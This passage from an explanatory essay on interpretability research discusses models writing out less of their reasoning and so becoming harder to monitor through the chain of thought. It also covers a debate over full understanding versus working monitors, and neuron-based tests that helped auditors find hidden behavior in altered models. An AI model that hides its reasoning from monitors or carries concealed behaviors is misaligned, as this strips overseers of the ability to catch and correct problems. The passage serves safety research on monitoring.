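Another concern is that models are putting less of their reasoning into words. Developers can catch many problems by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers have a greater need for tools that inspect a model's activations when the model writes out less of its reasoning.

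Lindsey and OpenAI's defender of the ambitious program start from nearly the same premise, that behavior will be a poor guide to what advanced models are doing. The defender concludes that researchers need full understanding, while Lindsey concludes that they need working monitors soon. The choice between them depends largely on how much time remains and whether simple monitors will keep working once developers start relying on them.

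Work on neurons at Anthropic has followed the same trend. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behavior in altered models. The vision researchers had mainly asked what a neuron detects, whereas these tests measured how useful neurons are, which would have satisfied DeepMind's team.

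Anthropic's change need not mean abandoning Amodei's target for 2027. That target was to detect most problems reliably, and it did not mention a complete account of the model. Monitors and investigations are a more direct way to reach it than a catalog of a billion concepts. But they may miss problems that no one has thought to look for, and finding such problems was one of the original reasons for wanting to understand every part of a model.
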